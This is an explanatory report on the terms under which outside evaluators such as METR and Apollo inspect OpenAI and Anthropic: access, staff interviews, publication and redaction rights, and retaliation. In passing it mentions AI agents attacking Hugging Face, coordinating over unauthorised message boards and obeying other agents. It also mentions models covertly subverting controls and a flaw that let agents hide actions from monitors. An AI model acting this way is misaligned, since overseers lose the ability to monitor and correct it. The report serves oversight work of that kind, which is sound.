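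Under the November agreements, OpenAI's assessors get some of the same resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. But thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, the workplace chat service. An evaluator who wants to know why engineers dismissed a warning may learn more from the engineers' chat messages than from official documents.

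A limit on computing power can restrict an evaluation as much as a short visit can. METR used an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). OpenAI allowed 40 million tokens a minute at first, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading them all once would take 2 hours and 43 minutes at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest. Each new question might require another reading.

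METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits in six days, an amount few small nonprofits could afford. The model's cybersecurity filters also hindered the analysis until OpenAI gave the team a version without them. Evaluators should settle usage limits and filters before they arrive, while there is still time to fix any problems.

### Talking to staff

In the summer, METR asked to speak to the OpenAI researchers who were investigating the incident. It interviewed nine of them in some depth and found them forthcoming, although they were busy and had little notice. The researchers explained how OpenAI had put the datasets together, which METR needed to know to judge what might be missing from them.

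Apollo has less freedom. Infobae reports that it may discuss confidential subjects only with authorised employees, and that formal conversations must go on record. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects these employees, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

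OpenAI has some reason for these rules. Many employees know secrets unrelated to the evaluation, and a written record protects both sides if they later disagree about what someone said. But employees are likely to be more guarded if their managers can read the record. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep the notes and show the company only the passages intended for publication, without naming the speaker.

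METR's October proposals include private interviews with staff. Anthropic's September pledge offered evaluators direct access to employees, but a manager could still sit in on those conversations. American nuclear inspectors have a legal right to speak to workers privately, while AI evaluators need that right written into their contracts.

### Who sets the questions

On 28 July METR published a list of questions that outsiders should try to answer after AI agents misbehave. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for the Hugging Face investigation. Six closely resembled questions on METR's list, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the agents' test had contributed to their behaviour.

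The agreement omitted three subjects on METR's list, namely whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour arose in training. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that, according to its public account, agents had been using in training since May.

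A company can reasonably add a question, and evaluators may need a narrow scope to finish in a few days. But readers need to know what the evaluators wanted to ask and could not. METR's report listed the missing subjects, and OpenAI had agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is organised around claims that Apollo will try to confirm or disprove. They concern subversion, in which a model covertly undermines the controls on itself or its successors:

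- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Specific claims make it harder for a company to declare itself safe based on one good test. But the parties still have to agree on which models and records count as evidence for each claim, and Apollo and OpenAI soon argued about this.

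### What stays off limits

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR. The evaluators' open letter of September accepted an exception for sensitive customer data. The other two exclusions need more care. Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a company and its lawyers, so a company that asks its lawyers to lead an incident review might claim that much of the review is privileged. A contract should state that the original logs and messages remain available even if lawyers have used them.

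Model architecture is a valuable secret, and an evaluator can study much of a model's behaviour without knowing it. But it matters for some questions. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators would learn less from its reasoning traces. The company could formally state whether its design does this without revealing the rest of it.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News. The promise is useful, but almost anything about training could count as intellectual property, and Apollo may not be able to tell why OpenAI refused a request. As a partial remedy, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and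 how this affected its conclusions.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which CNA describes as follows:

1. Evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly challenge.
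3. Evaluators have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is at this level.

Tiers of access let a company and an evaluator build trust before the company shares its most sensitive secrets. But Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic in the meantime. An evaluator who starts in the lowest tier should ask for written promotion criteria, such as security and competence, that the company cannot change after reading the evaluator's findings.

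### Who can end the work

The terms that Transluce published include a complaints procedure but no rule on early termination. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then raise them with the company's executives and with the Safety and Security Committee, through which the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee. It can therefore appeal to people outside OpenAI's management, though still within the wider organisation.

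A company may need to suspend an evaluator's access immediately after a security breach. If the company wants to stop access for any other reason, Harrow, the invented nonprofit, could ask for 30 days' notice, a written explanation, and the right to finish analysing the evidence it already has. Harrow should also be free to announce that the company ended the work. The same rules should apply if the company withdraws its approval of a key team member or cuts off the computing power, since either could end the evaluation in practice.

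### What METR proposed and what it got

METR published its October proposals a day before Anthropic announced their agreement. METR, as quoted by Mother Jones, says evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. That access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

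| METR's proposals | Anthropic | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Private interviews with staff | Direct access to employees, under the September pledge | Discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible |
| Code and infrastructure access comparable to an employee's | Systems roughly equivalent to those of risk teams, without model architecture | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run |
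| A broad survey of misaligned behaviour | Risks, incidents and company practices | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date |

Anthropic came much closer to the proposals. Its ban on sharing architectural details may still prevent METR from seeing some training code, since such code often reveals how a model is built.

At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, in a single run of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. METR can set its own priorities within the run. The run is the largest, which makes it a sensible place to start, but METR will not learn whether problems there also occur elsewhere in the company. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two have provisionally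 agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Later that month OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). When OpenAI announced the November agreements, it linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

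thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they do not fulfil the promise, because they are short pilots with limited access to staff and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. Balesni had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

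OpenAI says that this is only the first phase, that each assessor receives what its evaluation needs, and that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. These are reasonable arguments for starting with pilots, but Altman promised employee-like access. Transluce, which agreed to OpenAI's terms and has little reason to belittle them, says its own access is "not comparable" to that.

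In early December the argument extended to Apollo's pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Outside experts told the news site TechCrunch that this scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' goals. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

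Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Infobae, Chen said that the evaluators have OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Chen was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

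Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to judge how much they disagree. They may partly be talking about different things, since Chen was defending the access given for the first of Apollo's two stages, while Meinke was describing the whole assessment. But OpenAI had announced access to several models and checkpoints even for the first stage, and Apollo cannot tell from one training run whether other models have attempted subversion during internal use.

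The parties could have avoided some of this trouble by listing the models, training runs and dates before announcing the pilot. Apollo's terms restrict it to "agreed" claims and models, which leaves much to dispute if the parties settle those details later.

### Can six people examine a whole company?

After Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the agreement but argued that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some unread. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, was more enthusiastic and hoped that other AI companies would do the same.

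Six people can do a lot if the task is small enough. METR and Redwood together had three people at OpenAI for six days, a total of 18 person-days. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, at 21 working days a month, they will work 504 person-days. At eight hours a day, that is 4,032 hours, about twice what the US nuclear regulator used to spend inspecting each power plant in a year.

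Nuclear inspectors know a great deal about how reactors fail and can compare a plant with detailed technical rules, while AI evaluators are still working out what to look for, and the systems they examine change every few months. AI can help evaluators read more, but METR found in the summer that its AI assistants made mistakes a careful human researcher would have avoided, and it did not have time to check everything they produced.

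Krell's objection is therefore strong against any claim that a six-person team has examined a whole company, but much less so against a report on one training run. Krell suggests that Anthropic add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. METR has some money to grow, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but a contract would also need to let it bring in more people.

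### Signs of inadequate access

A negotiator can spot some problems in a draft contract, while others become clear only once the work begins.

- The company chooses the interviewees. Suppose twelve engineers worked on a system and three know about a serious fault. If Harrow picks four of the twelve at random, it has about a 75% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the four, the chance could be zero, even if the company only meant to offer its most senior people. Harrow should ask for a list of everyone who worked on the system and choose from it.
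- A manager or company lawyer sits in on interviews. The engineer may then give only answers that the employer would approve of. If the company insists on an observer for some subjects, Harrow should also have time alone with each person and a way for them to get in touch later.
- The company selects the records. Harrow should at least see the search terms and be able to change them, or draw its own random sample.
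- The scope stops short of the cause. An OpenAI researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases. This might explain why agents in the Hugging Face attack took instructions from other agents, but METR could not investigate it because training was out of scope. If the company will not open its training records, the report can describe what happened but should not reassure readers that it won't happen again.

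## Securing the right to publish

External evaluators with access to the right records still need permission to write about them, because a confidentiality agreement usually covers almost everything they learn inside a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its inspectors' reports by default, but AI evaluators have to negotiate for the right to publish. The contract should settle who can change the report, how long the company has to respond, and what readers will learn about anything the company removes.

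### From full approval to free publication

Under the most restrictive terms, the company approves the whole text. METR accepted such terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. Readers can take such a note as a reason to be careful, but they can't learn from it what the company changed.

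Sometimes the company publishes the results itself. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said that it published excerpts from evaluators' reports in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. It also said that it had the final say over the cards' content.

A right to redact is narrower than a right to approve, but how much narrower depends on what the company may remove. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 would allow redaction only to protect a few listed interests, such as privacy and security. Some contracts let the company remove anything not already public. Most of what an evaluator learns from deep access is not public, so under such a contract the company could remove nearly all the evidence and leave only the conclusions.

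Evaluators who test a released model through an ordinary account can usually publish freely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that such evaluators did not need OpenAI's approval. They can also publish whenever they like, but they can see only what a customer can.

| Terms | Who decides what appears | By when | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole text | The company | Whenever it answers, unless the contract sets a deadline | Only what the company allows |
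| Redaction of anything non-public | The evaluator decides the conclusions and the company decides the evidence | As above | Nothing, unless the evaluator has a separate right to disclose redactions |
| Redaction in categories fixed beforehand | The evaluator, except for material in those categories | A date in the contract | Ideally the place, category and importance of each removal |
| Free publication | The evaluator | When the evaluator is ready | The company removes nothing |

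Companies can respond quickly when they want to. METR sent Anthropic one review for approval on 4 March 2026 and published it eight days later. The next took 11 days, from 27 April to 8 May. But METR and Redwood Research finished testing OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents on 11 August and published their summary more than ten weeks later, on 22 October. Some of that time presumably went on writing and on fixing the faults they had found. If a contract sets no deadline for the company's review, the evaluator can't tell whether the company is being slow or refusing to approve publication.

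### The negotiations of October 2026

Dario Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the private talks to Reuters.

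The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets in their reports or carry them to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and preventing evaluators from working inside two AI companies at the same time. The second measure is reasonable for individuals, and it addresses the risk of leaks without restricting what they publish. But if a company applied it to a whole organisation, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose an evaluator that knows both.

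Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, described a harder problem. To judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property, which can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, both a rival and anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing would want to know how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research.

By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person familiar with them. Anthropic told Reuters that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

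The evidence for a change within three days is weak, since it comes from anonymous sources and only one of them described the later position. But such a change would fit the agreement Anthropic then announced on 15 October, which gave METR the right to publish without a veto.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR had recently worked for OpenAI on worse terms. OpenAI had approved the full text of METR's post in June. After the test of its monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and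 the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and OpenAI may have changed its practice by October. Still, if a company offers an evaluator its "standard practice", the evaluator should ask to see it in the contract.

Reuters also saw a contract whose wording can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such wording is common in commercial contracts, and a small nonprofit might sign it without much thought. But if the contract defines everything the company shares as confidential, the clause gives the company nearly as much power as a right to approve the whole report would. Negotiators should therefore read the definition of confidential information together with the publication clause.

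### The terms that evaluators got

| Agreement | The company's power over publication | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Can require narrowly defined redactions, but cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices | Can publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Must approve publication | Whatever Anthropic approves |
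| Apollo at OpenAI | Can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Bars public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Will publish which access requests OpenAI declined |

METR has the strongest terms of the four. If Anthropic removed a figure as commercially sensitive, METR could tell readers that it thought the public needed the figure. Anthropic could still keep the figure secret, but it would have to defend the redaction in public. How often this happens will depend on what "narrowly defined" means in the contract.

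Anthropic keeps the right to approve what newer evaluators such as SecureBio publish while they learn how its models work. Their inexperience is a good reason to check their drafts for errors and leaks, but the rights to comment and redact would be enough for that. Approval rights also let Anthropic block a report that is accurate and reveals no secrets.

Apollo plans to publish two reports on OpenAI, one on the incentives that training gives models and one on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will list the questions that Apollo could not assess. In Apollo's account of the terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request redactions "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "request" leaves open who has the final say when Apollo objects to a redaction. A contract should settle this before the report is written.

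Transluce's restriction matters because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. Suppose Harrow, the invented nonprofit, tests two public models and two internal ones, and only the internal ones cheat. If Harrow can report only the public results, its readers will think better of the company than Harrow does. Harrow could ask for the restriction on each model to end when the company releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first. Until then, Harrow should be free to say that it has results it cannot share.

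Even an evaluator that controls the text of its report may change it to suit the company. After investigating the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters. Some of these edits may well have improved the report. To let readers judge such edits, an evaluator can keep the company's comments in writing and publish a short account of the changes it made in response.

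### Facts learned from staff

Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or independent evidence supports it. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving assessors statements about what they have learned informally.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Harrow over lunch that the software monitoring the company's AI agents was off for nine days in May. Under Apollo's terms, Harrow could not publish this. It could ask the company to attest to it, or look for a nine-day gap in the logs and publish what it found there. If the company refused to attest and Harrow could not see the logs, Harrow could still report the refusal and explain how the missing evidence limited its conclusions.

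The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report. The engineer might have been thinking of a test system, for example. But readers learn more from a refusal when Harrow can describe it precisely. They will know where to look if Harrow writes that "the company declined to attest that its monitoring ran throughout May", but not if it writes only that "the company declined one attestation". Harrow should therefore have the right to publish the wording of each attestation it requests. It also has to word its requests carefully, because a precise one may reveal who talked.

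Attestations can also be wrong. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind its report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's actions could contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

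METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not publish the answers. Anthropic seems to have acted in good faith, but without METR's follow-up question the mistake might have gone uncorrected. A contract should let the evaluator test and publish an attestation, and require the company to correct one that turns out to be false.

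### Silent withdrawal

In May 2026 METR published a report on whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the work proceeded:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
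3. Each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR called not requiring company approval a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But it also let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of non-public information. A company that disliked METR's private report on it could therefore leave without the public learning that it had taken part.

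Letting companies withdraw from an assessment before publication can make the whole industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join an assessment and three of them have serious problems. If two of those three withdraw, the public report covers eight companies, only one of which has serious problems. Even if every sentence in the report is accurate, readers would conclude that 12.5% of companies have serious problems, when the true figure is 30%.

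The option to leave also affects the companies that stay. If one of them threatens to leave, the evaluator could lose months of work while the company would face no public consequences, so the evaluator has a reason to concede smaller points.

METR stands by its conclusions but was unusually frank about this kind of pressure, writing that its need for good working relationships had influenced both the offer of silent withdrawal and its judgement calls during the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers or regulators might find them useful.

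Silent withdrawal may be justified in a first pilot, since some companies might otherwise have refused to join. For later assessments, the evaluator could publish a list of participants on the first day. In the example above, readers would then know that two companies had left, and that between one and three of the ten had serious problems.

In early 2026, Anthropic agreed that METR could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could veto METR's review, but if it had done so, people could have asked what had happened to the review.

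### How to judge a redaction

METR has used four criteria to assess what Anthropic removed from the public versions of its sabotage reports:

- Scope, meaning the general nature and extent of the redactions.
- Justification, or whether METR agrees with the reasons that Anthropic gives publicly.
- Balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality, which is whether the missing information bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

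METR applied these criteria to five redactions in March 2026. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR broadly accepted the label but noted that one of the four passages contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic had justified the fifth on public safety grounds, but METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate.

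On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little harm to itself. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

An evaluator can use the same criteria to push for more openness. In 2025 METR thought some redacted information about the differences between models was important to its assessment, and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final report then described the kind of information Anthropic had shared with METR, but the estimates themselves stayed secret.

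However, the criteria apply only to passages that a company has visibly removed, and a company can avoid redactions by never putting sensitive evidence in the report. Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether AI could automate research had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points this out and adds that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

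The same review shows that a company with a veto may still tolerate criticism. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion. Anthropic could have blocked the review but allowed its publication without redactions. METR still said it wanted to move away from general vetoes, since a future unwelcome finding might matter more to the company.

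### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, depended more on information the public could not see. METR's *Updates* page lists the first review, on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, under 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed. But it told readers that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

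METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. According to the report, Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

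METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reported no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted the bottleneck analysis, which thezvi complained about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's choice among them.

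Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

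This is a good argument for hiding the methods that speed up research, but a weaker one for hiding the size of the speed-up. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below double. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be more than double.

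METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to that threshold. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Publishing the number corrected the misleading impression without giving competitors a method they could copy.

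McCandlish said this study is separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and began well before it. The new agreement with METR allows only "narrowly defined" redactions, but if the definition includes anything commercially sensitive, Anthropic could remove the same evidence for the same reason.

### A checklist for the contract

Deadlines work best if the undisputed parts of a report can appear on time. Suppose an evaluator, Harrow, sends its draft to the company on 1 March, and the company has 14 days to request redactions. On 15 March Harrow publishes everything except the disputed passages. Senior staff on both sides have until 20 March to agree on those. If they can't, an independent referee has ten days to decide, so the rest of the report is out by 30 March, except for anything the referee agrees should stay secret.

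Urgent dangers need a separate rule because publishing too soon can do harm. METR and Redwood found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had good reason to fix it before anyone published the details. It later said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A contract can delay publication of such details while requiring immediate warnings and a chance to test the repair.

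The time limits below are suggestions:

- Announcement: The evaluator may name the company and the questions on the first day, and may say if either side ends the work early.
- Comments: The company may correct errors and suggest changes within 14 days, but the evaluator decides whether to accept them.
- Redactions: The company may remove only information in listed categories, and never because a finding is unfavourable.
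- Deadline: If the company does not respond within 14 days, the evaluator may publish.
- Disclosure: The report marks each redaction and its category, and the evaluator may say whether its conclusions depend on the missing material and in which direction it points.
- Disputes: A referee whom both sides chose before the work began, and who is bound by the same confidentiality rules, decides within ten days. The evaluator may publicly criticise the result without revealing the secret.
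- Staff information: The company answers a request for an attestation within seven days. The evaluator may publish the request and any refusal.
- Unreleased models: Restrictions on results end when the company releases the model, or after six months.
- Urgent dangers: The evaluator may immediately warn the company's board, the relevant authorities and anyone in direct danger. The company may delay publication of details that would help an attacker until it has fixed the problem, for up to 90 days, and must let the evaluator test the fix.
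- Later statements: If the company publicly misdescribes the findings, the evaluator may correct it at once, using anything already cleared for publication.

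## Protecting invited evaluators and the staff who speak to them

An evaluator with the right to publish can still be penalized for publishing. The company decides whether to sign another agreement, how much computing power the evaluator gets, and whether the employees who helped keep their jobs. It can often change any of these without breaking its contract, and outsiders may never learn why.

### How a company can penalise an evaluator

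| Penalty | What the evaluator would notice | How hard it is to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access early | Closed accounts and a termination letter | Moderately hard: the date is clear, but the company can cite security |
| Not renewing the agreement | Nothing until it expires | Very hard: the company owed nothing after that date |
| Narrowing the scope | Refused requests, or fewer models and records than expected | Hard, unless the contract lists what the company must provide |
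| Choosing a rival | The rival's announcement | Very hard: the company may simply prefer the rival's skills |
| Withholding money or computing credits | Late payments or lower usage limits | Moderately hard for money the company owes, very hard for free credits |
| Suing for breach of confidence | A lawyer's letter or a court filing | The lawsuit is obvious, but its motive is hard to prove |

Short agreements make non-renewal a serious threat. Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks. According to thezvi, the two organisations share an "intent" to follow it with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027. If Transluce's first report is harsh and the second assessment never happens, Transluce will lose the more useful assessment without OpenAI having broken any commitment.

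Patterns across many agreements could reveal retaliation, but there are too few evaluators for this to work well. Suppose ten evaluators publish favourable reports and companies renew eight of their agreements, while five publish critical reports and companies renew two. The renewal rates are 80% and 40%, but the gap is weak evidence of retaliation because critics would receive two or fewer of the ten renewals about one time in six by chance alone. Comparisons are harder still when the agreements differ as much as OpenAI's four did in November.

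Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its pilot also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from an ordinary disagreement. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI was punishing Apollo, which had not yet reported any findings from the pilot. But if OpenAI had narrowed the scope after a bad report, outsiders would have seen much the same exchange, with Apollo complaining that it had less access than it expected and OpenAI replying that the complaint was misleading. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not specify what was inaccurate in the complaint. The other three assessors either declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not respond, so outsiders could not compare their experience with Apollo's.

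A lawsuit is easier to notice, but the company may have an arguable case, because an evaluator does hold its secrets. The company may not even need to win. Suppose Harrow, the invented nonprofit, has an annual budget of $1.2 million and defending itself would cost $600,000. A lawyer's letter might be enough to make its director cut a paragraph from a report, and readers would never know about the letter.

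Harrow can make retaliation easier to detect by keeping a dated record of its requests and the company's answers. Suppose the company granted 18 of 20 requests in the two months before it saw Harrow's draft and 6 of 20 in the two months after. The company's board would have good reason to ask what changed, though the drop would not prove retaliation, since the later requests may have been more sensitive.

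### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who help an evaluator can lose more than the evaluator does. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on the incident, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

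The fullest account of the events is a Wall Street Journal report, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt them. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI chat channel and helped write a similar proposal inside the company.

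METR then hired Greenblatt on contract to help investigate the Hugging Face incident. This put him in an awkward position, because he was studying OpenAI's confidential records while campaigning on how companies should design their models. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

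The researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the only reason, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
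- Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal on model designs with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang's account does not involve METR. She says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says that she later asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She says that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.

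OpenAI's explanation has been consistent but vague. On 9 October it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which makes its case against Wang hard to follow.

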